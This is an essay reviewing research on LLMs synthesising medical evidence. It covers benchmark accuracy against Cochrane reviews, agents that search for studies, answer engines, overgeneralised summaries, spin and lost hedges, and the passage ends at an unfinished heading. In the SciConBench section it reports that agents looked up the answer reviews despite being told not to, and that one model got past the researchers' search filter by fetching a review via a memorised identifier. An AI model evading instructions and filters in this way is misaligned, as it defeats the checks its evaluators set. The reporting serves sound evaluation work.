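MedEvidence measures how often a model's verdict matches the Cochrane reviewers' when both have the same studies. The researchers turned each of 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into a question comparing an outcome under one treatment with the same outcome under another. Models received the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest. They had to choose among five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect (the reviewers analysed the data but could draw no conclusion) and insufficient data (there was too little to analyse). The researchers kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

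DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 25 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, about the same as always answering "no difference", so it was clearly using the studies.

Three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions with the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. Together they got 43 of 60 answers right (71.7%), and the best of them scored 75%. That result is compatible with a true average from about 60% to 80%, so the clinicians' lead over DeepSeek V3 is plausible but not well established. They also agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.43).

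Models did best when the reviewers had found a difference and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They seldom chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". Their accuracy also rose steadily with the reviewers' certainty rating for the evidence.

GPT-4.1's answer on fluids during surgery is typical. The model was asked whether giving less fluid leads to more or fewer major complications than adjusting fluids to measurements of the patient's circulation. Complication rates were 15% with less fluid and 5% with adjusted fluids in one trial, and 8% and 2% in another. Neither difference was statistically significant, and two other trials found almost no difference. GPT-4.1 concluded that the evidence "consistently shows no significant difference" and answered "no difference". But a threefold difference that misses significance in a small trial is poor evidence that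 two treatments are equivalent. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the trials were flawed, imprecise and only indirectly relevant.

In other cases, models repeated a study's own claim without checking it. One trial tested methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the treated group and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue, but a significant change in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference. No model got this question right. DeepSeek R1 likewise accepted a result about the drug doxepin that the reviewers had set aside because it was based on 12 patients.

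### Weaknesses in the answer key

The answer key makes some of these errors look worse than they are. Where reviewers reported "no significant difference", the MedEvidence team recorded "no difference", the same confusion for which GPT-4.1 was marked wrong. One question asked whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. None of the three trials found a statistically significant difference in its main analysis (p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08), but the third found a benefit among patients who received their assigned treatment. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong, though a careful reader might well agree with it.

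The answer key also leaves out most differences in certainty. The correct answer is "lower" whether a review found that a drug "reduces" an outcome or that it "may reduce" it. A model can therefore get full marks without distinguishing strong findings from weak ones, except where the reviewers were too uncertain to name a direction. The answers "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" occur almost entirely among the questions with the weakest evidence, so the models' poor accuracy on weak evidence partly reflects how seldom they choose those answers.

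Models also had little chance of detecting some flaws, because for about two thirds of the articles they were given only the abstract, which seldom mentions poor concealment or missing data. But DeepSeek V3 had the full article for a question comparing daily coronavirus testing of pupils and staff with ten days of isolation, and it still answered "no difference" without mentioning that test results were missing for many staff. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain, partly because of those missing results.

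### When no single study gives the right answer

The team also checked whether each study, read alone, supported the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 answered 92.45% of questions correctly when every study supported that answer and 41.21% when none did. The 92.45% figure is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study supported. For questions with only one study, the comparison mostly checks whether the model gives the same answer twice. Two clinicians repeated a sample of these judgments and agreed with the model on 74% of them.

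The lower figure, 41%, is for questions where no study supports the right answer, so strict vote counting would get none of them right. Misjudged studies probably account for some of DeepSeek V3's correct answers, but the model may also sometimes use a better method than counting.

A more detailed prompt did not solve the problem. It told the model to work as a Cochrane author, record each study's design and population, and grade the study using a table that ran from systematic reviews of trials down to expert opinion. Accuracy still rose with the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score fell by nearly 20%. The table may have been the wrong tool, because a ranking of study designs can do little to separate one randomised trial from another, and *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) describes the MedEvidence articles as reports of such trials. The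 reviewers doubted the evidence for reasons such as small samples and unblinded assessors.

Putting three solved examples in the prompt helped some models. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above the best score without examples, but DeepSeek V3 fell to 57.5%. Part of Maverick's gain probably came from giving its answer in the required form, which it had often failed to do before, rather than from weighing evidence better. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, and DeepSeek V3 once lost a mark because it put the correct answer in bold type.

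All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) ran a second test of the same kind in *MedMeta*, asking models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Even with the right studies supplied, the best model scored only 3.17 out of 5. When some of the evidence was false, every model they tested worked it into a coherent but wrong conclusion.

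### Trials of bowling balls and heroin

Mo and colleagues tested how far models will go in accepting the evidence they are given. They took the 203 MedEvidence questions that had a clear answer and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas. After dropping three cases that the model doing the rewriting refused to produce, they put the remaining 809 altered questions to nine models.

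Without the trial reports, the models often answered that the effect was uncertain, at least when the format offered that choice. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been right for the original treatment. A prompt that told them to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with that prompt, each model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the substitutes than for the original treatments. In up to 80% of answers about dangerous substances, the models' reasoning contained no sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes a model explained the oddity away, as when one suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

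Mo and colleagues also examined the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a classifier on these activations to tell real treatments from everyday objects, then used it to track the word "toaster" through an altered trial report. At first the activations resembled those for an object, but after about six mentions they resembled those for a treatment. They did not shift completely when "toaster" was inserted into random sentences from trial reports. The model seems to have represented the toaster correctly at first, then lost that representation as the report went on.

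Two attempted remedies had small effects. In one, another model flagged implausible evidence before the main model answered. In the other, the main model first answered from memory and then saw its own answer beside the reports. Both remedies made the models more likely to notice the problem, but the models still tended to follow the evidence.

It's debatable whether the models were wrong to accept the reports. They were asked what the studies show, and a model that rejected every surprising result would be useless for reading new research. Accepting a report about a made-up word is reasonable, since a new drug's name is also unfamiliar to a model the first time it appears. But a clinician who read that mustard gas had improved survival would suspect the document. The experiment tests whether models discount evidence because its claim is implausible, but not whether they discount a trial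 for poor methods, because the substitutions left the methods unchanged.

### Agents that find their own studies

Patients and doctors rarely give an AI system the right set of studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes SciConBench, a benchmark in which the system must find the studies as well as draw a conclusion from them. It turns the stated objective of a Cochrane review into a question and compares the system's answer with the reviewers' conclusions. The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised them.

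The agents could still look up the answer online. Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, recalls that they searched for the Cochrane reviews even when the prompt told them not to. The team therefore built a filter between the agents and the web. It removes search results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around the filter by using an identifier it had memorised to request a review from another database, and the team then blocked that route. In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter caught about 97% of those that gave away the answer.

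To score an answer, a program splits it into single facts. An LLM then marks each fact as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither. It also checks how many of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions appear in the answer. The formulas are:

precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the answer covers

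F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 30 facts, of which 14 are supported and two are contradicted. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 14/30 × 28/30 = 0.44. If it covers three of the ten facts in the reviewers' conclusions, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.36. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best result in the main test, a similar 0.337. It scored 0.508 without the filter.

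Filtered web access did little to improve scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory, 0.382 with the open web and 0.297 with the filtered web. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower with the filtered web (0.300) than from memory (0.332).

A later round in September 2026 used 185 newer reviews. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411 with the filter on, and six other models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the most facts of any model (recall 0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264), so its F1 was only 0.312. Because the rounds used different reviews, the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

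### What an F1 of 0.34 means

The F1 of 0.337 is low mostly because o3-deep-research included material the Cochrane reviewers left out and missed points they made. It doesn't mean that two thirds of an answer is wrong. With the filter on, 45.0% of the facts the agent wrote had support in the Cochrane review and 6.3% contradicted it. The other 48.7% did neither, and many of those may have been true but about matters the reviewers didn't discuss.

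Jung and colleagues ran the reviewers' own conclusions through the scoring program as if an agent had written them, and the conclusions scored 0.95. This shows that the program can recognise a correct answer, but not how well people would do, because nobody has had a second expert team answer the same questions. A team that reached the same verdict but stressed different outcomes would lose marks too. The otto-SR results suggest that Cochrane's reviewers also miss studies, so an agent might lose marks for a correct conclusion that draws on a trial they overlooked.

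Doctors often disagreed about individual facts. Two of them gave the same label for support or contradiction in 69% of cases (κ = 0.52), and agreed on whether an answer covered a reviewer's fact in 83% (κ = 0.66). Labels from GPT-5.4-mini, the LLM that did the scoring, matched each doctor's labels about as often as the doctors' labels matched each other. The averages are more reliable than any single label because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of facts, but systematic errors remain. For example, the scoring model sometimes failed to recognise two clinical terms as synonyms, which would lower the score of an agent that paraphrases freely.

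Filtering out pages that contain the word "Cochrane" is sensible in a test of whether an agent can weigh evidence and draw a conclusion for itself, but the unfiltered score is closer to what users get. Anyone with a health question can read a Cochrane review, and a good assistant ought to find it and report its conclusion. The filter can also remove legitimate evidence, such as a trial report or guideline that cites a Cochrane review.

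### How the conclusions go wrong

Jung and colleagues read the complete logs of 20 randomly chosen runs to find out where the agents failed. In 18, the agent went wrong in drawing a conclusion from what it had found. In six, it went wrong in searching for or choosing sources, so at least four runs had both problems. Some agents claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review that described it that way. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

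The team also examined 30 conclusions by hand and found that agents often overstated or understated the quality of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, a low-salt eating plan, prevents cardiovascular disease, although the reviewers had rated the certainty low to very low. Other agents described high- or moderate-certainty findings as weak. Because the errors run in both directions, they make strong and weak findings look more alike, and readers can't correct for this by trusting every answer a little less.

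Jung and colleagues call this a common failure, but they do not count how many of the 30 conclusions or 20 logs had it. Their scores combine misstated certainty with every other kind of error. SciConBench therefore shows that agents blur the difference between strong and weak evidence, but not how often they do so.

Agents also merged separate outcomes into one general claim. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro wrote that programmes for young children with obesity "consistently improve" physical activity, diet and knowledge. The reviewers concluded that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

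Some apparent errors are open to dispute. The team's main example of a reversed finding concerns surgery for bleeding in the brain. The reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. With access to the open web, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. Both statements could be accurate, because the agent was describing large trials of one kind of operation, while the reviewers were describing clot removal in general and used "may" to mark low certainty. The agent's answer is still at best incomplete, since a reader who saw only that answer would miss a possible benefit.

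### Medical answer engines

Millions of people already rely on systems that do this kind of work. OpenAI reports that 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. OpenEvidence, a search-and-answer service for clinicians, reports more than 200 million consultations. Jung cites reports that more than 80% of US physicians use AI systems in their work, though that figure includes many uses besides asking about treatments.

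Jung and colleagues put the 268 questions to OpenEvidence and to two Google products, the AI Overview that appears above search results and the chatbot-like AI Mode. They used no filter, so all three systems could have drawn on the published reviews. The table adds o3-deep-research for comparison:

| System | F1 | Facts supported | Facts contradicted | Answers with at least one contradiction | Reviewers' facts covered |
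|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 59.8% | 3.0% | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 52.4% | 5.5% | 56.3% | 33.6% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 46.8% | 6.2% | 59.0% | 35.2% |
| o3-deep-research, open web | 0.508 | 60.9% | 3.6% | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| o3-deep-research, filtered web | 0.337 | 45.0% | 6.3% | 73.1% | 31.5% |

The contradiction rates of 50.8% to 59.0% depend heavily on answer length. OpenEvidence contradicted the review about half as often per fact as Google, but its rate per answer was only slightly lower because its answers contained nearly 30 facts each, compared with about 17 for Google. Longer answers are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the scoring model wrongly marked just 1% of facts as contradictions, it would flag about a quarter of 30-fact answers that contained none. The doctors' reference set had only 110 facts that did not contradict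 a review, too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%. A reversed treatment effect and a misstated detail also count equally, so the rates don't show how many answers would have misled a doctor or patient about what to do.

Coverage was also poor, and this measure is less sensitive to rare false alarms. Even OpenEvidence left out about half of the points in the reviewers' conclusions. Jung and colleagues attribute this to poor synthesis, since the reviews were available. That is reasonable, but the audit did not record which pages the systems read, so some systems may never have opened the relevant review.

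The audit's prompts may have made the systems look more careful than they usually are. Every question ended with an instruction to use the best available evidence and to discuss its strengths, limitations, uncertainty and contradictions. Few patients would add that, so the answers they get may contain fewer warnings about weak evidence.

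## Writing the summary

An AI system can find the right studies, read them correctly and still mislead people when it summarizes the findings. In GRADE's standard wording, a single word such as "probably" can convey the certainty rating, and a model may cut that word when it shortens the text.

### How a sentence loses its limits

Four features of a sentence help readers judge how far to trust and apply a finding. A quantifier, such as "58% of participants", gives the share of people who had the result. The past tense shows that the claim is about what happened in a particular study. Naming the population shows who took part, and a hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", shows how sure the writer is.

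In an invented trial, 180 women with mild knee arthritis took either drug A or a placebo. Pain eased in 52 of the 90 women on the drug (58%) and in 41 of the 90 on placebo (46%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 27, so the drug may have no effect at all. Suppose that each summary below is a rewrite of the one above it:

| Summary | Lost in this version |
|---|---|
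| Among 180 women aged 60 to 75 with mild knee arthritis, pain eased in 58% of those who took drug A for 12 weeks and 46% of those who took a placebo, so the drug may relieve pain in this group. | nothing |
| Drug A may have relieved pain in women aged 60 to 75 with mild knee arthritis. | the numbers, the placebo, the duration |
| Drug A may relieve pain in older women with knee arthritis. | the past tense, the exact ages, "mild" |
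| Drug A relieves arthritis pain in older people. | the hedge, the sex, the joint |
| People with arthritis pain should try drug A. | the age group, and a description has become advice |

Although most of these edits look harmless, a careful writer might also use the fourth version to describe a drug supported by twenty large trials. A reader who saw both sentences would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

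The claim sounds more certain without "may". Cutting "women aged 60 to 75" makes it cover more people and hides what GRADE calls indirectness, because readers can no longer see that nobody tested the drug on men.

### Counting overgeneralisations

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how often LLMs broaden a conclusion in this way. The study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most summarised one of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Two people coded each original and each summary as "generalised" if its conclusions contained a generic (a statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense or a recommendation to act. A third person recoded 100 texts without knowing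 where they came from. The coding was reliable, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had them much more often:

| Generalised summaries out of 100 | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
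| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They subtracted the 20 abstracts that were already generalised from the figures in the table to get this range. The range understates how often the models broadened a narrow conclusion, because it is a share of all the abstracts and only 80 had a narrow conclusion. After a plain request, LLaMA broadened 71 of those 80 (89%), ChatGPT-4o 48 (60%) and DeepSeek 29 (36%).

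One of the abstracts was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that either of two once-weekly doses improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks, without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients, but left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo, the duration and the lack of an effect on body mass index.

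Human experts did better than the models on the full articles. The short summaries that NEJM Journal Watch writes for clinicians were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times those of the human writers, though the ratio of how often they generalised was smaller. On the abstracts, for example, LLaMA's odds were 39 times the original authors', but it generalised about four and a half times as often (89% against 20%). Peters and Chin-Yee point out that Journal Watch's writers are experts addressing other experts. University press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might not have done so well.

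Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled their odds of generalising, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the instruction works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. They did not test this idea, and they tried only one wording of the instruction, so the problem may be specific to that wording.

The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the models' summaries and the abstracts. But this is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was faithful, because it generalised in 40 of 100 summaries, twice the rate of the abstracts. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. LLaMA 2 generalised in 51 summaries and LLaMA 3.3 in 89, though the preview of ChatGPT-4.5 did so in only 41. One possible reason is that developers train models on human ratings, and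 raters may prefer confident answers that apply to everyone.

### When a broader claim is fair

In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that broader wording isn't always a mistake. The coders checked whether a summary went further than the original text, but not whether the evidence justified the broader wording. In one example, an abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population, the comparison and the result but changed "was" to "is", and this counted as an overgeneralisation. Grawitch argues that readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a study, and that researchers generalise far more freely in discussion sections.

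Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that science needs broad claims when the evidence supports them, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for them now. But they argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants the claims in that text, which its authors may have kept narrow because their data didn't support broader ones.

GRADE's vocabulary supports Grawitch here. GRADE recommends the wording "Drug A reduces pain" for a high-certainty finding, but the coding scheme would mark that sentence as generalised because it is in the present tense and has no quantifier. The rates therefore measure how often models drop limits, but not how often the evidence required them. But a single trial seldom justifies high certainty, so many of the broader claims probably did go too far.

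The most important question for flattening is whether models broaden weak findings as readily as strong ones. The study did not rate the evidence, so it can't show this directly. But when a model states 89 of 100 conclusions in the same broad form, that form can hardly help a reader tell which are well supported.

People overstate findings too, including the findings of this study. Utrecht University, where Peters works, covered the study in a news item titled *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. It reports that LLMs produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study's coders never judged whether a conclusion was accurate.

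### How readers take a broad claim

Generics are risky partly because readers accept them easily. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, explain that a generic can be true despite exceptions and that people accept it on very little evidence. A single exception makes a statement about all patients false, but "statins reduce cardiovascular events" could refer to some, most or all of the people who take statins.

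In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether laypeople, scientists and LLMs read such claims in the same way. They wrote 18 research conclusions in three forms: a generic, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". On five-point scales, 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees rated how widely each claim applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same in 50 runs each.

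Overall, participants thought generics applied more widely than past-tense claims (by 0.36 points) or hedged ones (by 0.30). Psychologists and biomedical researchers thought the generics applied less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. The gap in credibility ratings was larger, with ChatGPT-5 more than a point above laypeople. A scientist may therefore mean a generic narrowly, while both the public and a chatbot may read it more broadly.

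The ratings don't show who was right. The benefit of statins is well established, so a high rating for that claim may be correct, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings. Fifty runs of one model are also less informative than fifty people, because the runs all come from the same system.

The results cast doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that developers make chatbots summarise studies in the past tense. In the later study, psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's when a generic became a past-tense claim. Laypeople still thought the past-tense claims applied widely, so the change of tense may give them little warning.

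Readers also dislike some hedges. The researchers asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the bare generic. Several thought "might" was too vague to be useful, and one remarked that nobody needs a study to say that something might work. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, often because it was direct and easy to understand, but DeepSeek chose it in only 4%.

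### Abstracts that overstate their own results

A model can also repeat its source faithfully and still mislead, because the source, often just an abstract, may already claim too much.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), the LLM GPT-OSS 120B scored how strongly articles in eight journals claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The claims were weakest in the discussion in every journal except the two in the humanities and social sciences. This counts against Grawitch's view that abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper, though researchers can state their main result carefully in the discussion and still speculate widely there about what it means.

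The evidence is limited because all eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and one model did all the scoring. Thelwall considers a human check unnecessary because the aim was to learn how an LLM reads the claims. But the model received the whole article when it scored each section, so the test doesn't show how it would have scored the abstract without the rest of the article.

Abstracts in at least one field are becoming less cautious. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after LLMs came into wide use, the frequency of hedging words in abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. LLM-assisted writing may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because an earlier study that Thelwall cites found that hedging declined in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021.

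Medical researchers call it spin when the report of a study makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main kinds. Authors may report results selectively, for instance by leaving out an outcome that did not improve. They may draw a conclusion that their results don't support, or extend a result to people they did not study. Audits in different fields of medicine found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that had failed to confirm their hypothesis.

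Spin affects experts as well as the public. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies by Boutron and colleagues. In 2010, Boutron's team found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials with no significant effect on the main outcome. In 2014, the team took 30 such abstracts about cancer treatments and rewrote each without spin, keeping the length within 25 words of the original and hiding the names of the treatments. Clinicians and researchers then rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 0.71 points higher for the versions with spin, although they judged those trials somewhat less rigorous.

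### Models and spin

Yun and colleagues gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models trained on medical text, and asked whether each abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. The medical models were no better than the general ones.

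The models then answered the same questions as Boutron's experts. On average, the models rated a treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, almost five times the experts' increase. Ratings rose more for all 22 models than for the experts.

Part of that shift may be reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract sometimes reported different facts. In a trial of a technique for detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, the version with spin gave the detection rates for women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% against 11.4%), while the neutral version gave the rates for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%, p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini scored the benefit at 7 for the version with spin and 3 for the neutral one, but a reader who saw only the larger difference would have some reason to score it higher.

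The neutral versions also sometimes overclaimed in the other direction. In a breast cancer trial, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease got worse in the two groups, was 0.92, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.14. The authors concluded that their treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative. The neutral version called it "not more effective". Neither statement follows, because the interval allows for anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one.

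These problems affected the experts and the models alike, so they can't explain why the models shifted so much more. People and models might use a ten-point scale differently, which could explain some of the gap. If people mostly keep to the middle, their shifts will be smaller even when the wording influences them just as much.

Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old reader. Three LLMs then scored the benefit from these summaries alone, and their scores were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract had spin. The difference was similar for the abstracts themselves, so the rewriting did not remove the spin, and there is no clear sign that it added any. The size of the difference depended mainly on which model did the scoring. No lay readers took part, so the effect on patients is unknown.

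### Detecting spin without discounting it

Spin affected the models' ratings more than the experts', even for the models that were best at detecting it. This can happen because detecting spin requires a model to compare the abstract's conclusion with the result for the main outcome, while rating benefit does not. A model can rate benefit from the general tone of the abstract, where phrases like "clinically meaningful increase" suggest a high score. Similarly, GPT-5.5 counted a second report of the same trial as independent support, although it could identify the repeat when asked directly.

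If this explanation is right, making the model do the comparison before it answers should help, because an LLM's later words depend on what it has already written. Yun and colleagues tried several prompts along these lines. The table shows how many points higher the models rated the benefit when the abstract had spin:

| Prompt | 30 cancer trials | 150 trials in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Question about benefit only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
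| With the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| With the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect spin first, then answer, in one prompt | 1.14 | some reduction |

On the cancer trials, asking for both steps in one prompt worked better than supplying the correct verdict. This suggests that making the comparison helps a model more than being given the result, although the prompts also differed in other ways. On the larger set, the two-step prompt helped less, and supplying a model's own earlier verdict made no difference. GPT-4o had written the neutral versions for that set, and the models detected spin correctly only 60% of the time, so their verdicts were a poor guide.

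The corrective prompts may make a model sceptical of every abstract, which would narrow the gap between the two versions but also lower the ratings of treatments that work. The test could not detect this because all 30 cancer trials had failed to show a significant effect on their main outcome. To rule it out, researchers would need to include trials with clear benefits and check that their ratings stay high.

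The 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The more recent work by Ajdovec and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they tested only small, older models on one part of the problem, which was deciding whether the outcome a trial reported matched the one it had planned to measure. For example, "pain" does not match a planned outcome of "pain severity and knee range of motion". The best combination of three models had an F1 score of 0.78. Earlier researchers had reached 0.87 to 0.90 with smaller models trained specifically for the task, though on a somewhat easier version of the data. Adding an instruction to reject partial matches caused one model, Llama 3, to miss two thirds of the true matches.

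### Newer models

Grawitch tried the three prompts from the 2025 study on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same overgeneralisations did not reliably appear, but this was an informal check with a single article. Larger tests of newer models have measured whether a rewrite keeps the certainty of the original, which is slightly different from measuring overgeneralisation.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them as newspaper sentences. They also used 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each rewrite with its original, without labels showing which was which, and picked the one that sounded more certain. In a check with 129 people, their judgments varied a good deal, but GPT-5.4-mini matched the consensus better than the average person did.

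The largest models they tested still changed the certainty of many sentences:

| | Science news: raised | Science news: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: raised | Radiology paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Models from 2026 therefore still lose this information, though not always in the direction that earlier work suggests. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of science news twice as often as it raised it. When human journalists wrote about the same findings, their sentences differed in certainty from the originals in only 23.9% of cases. The comparison is rough, because the journalists were writing whole articles for their own readers, but it makes errors by the judging model unlikely to account for most of the changes.

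The clearest evidence of flattening comes from the study's five smaller models. Four of them made 50% to 75% of the least certain-sounding scientific findings sound more certain, and 20% to 50% of the most certain-sounding ones sound less certain. Some of this is inevitable, since a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, but it still brings weak and strong findings closer together. Belem and colleagues counted the changes but didn't measure their size, so it isn't clear how much of the original difference remained.

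When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology reports repeatedly, the share of sentences whose certainty it had raised grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first paraphrase.

Belem and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. The share of sentences that came out more or less certain than the original fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The remaining changes were about equally split between increases and decreases in certainty, so there was no longer an overall bias towards confidence.

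The two groups disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of zero, and recommended that setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. Their study used different models and measured certainty rather than breadth, so the two results could both be right. Still, a user has no good reason to expect that a lower temperature will preserve the strength of a finding.

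Models can also remove hedges from patients' records. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to summarise clinical documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned roughly two in five of the labelled expressions into definite statements, such as "pneumonia" for "possible pneumonia". Some hedges were still lost when the models were told to preserve them. The error rate may be lower for ordinary notes, because Du and colleagues favoured documents with many kinds of uncertain wording. A check also found that only 82% of the labels were correct.

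A model may also struggle to choose the right hedge. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models received lists of 100 estimated probabilities for an event, such as a flood. They had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty. All nine models mostly described certainty with middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers. Giving them the key statistics did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the numbers.

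The test's design partly explains the low scores for certainty. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points, so even the least certain predictions were fairly precise. The scoring also penalised models for leaving phrases unused. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the spread of the estimates as the measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Nobody gave people the same task, and they might have used "somewhat certain" just as often.

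## Citation errors and the spread of weak claims

Once a summary is published, other writers may cite it instead of the studies it describes. If the summary overstated a weak finding, every paper that repeats the overstatement adds another reference for it. A reader who sees a long row of references may think the claim is well supported, even though nobody has run a new experiment. Researchers were building up weak claims this way long before LLMs.

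### A claim about a muscle disease

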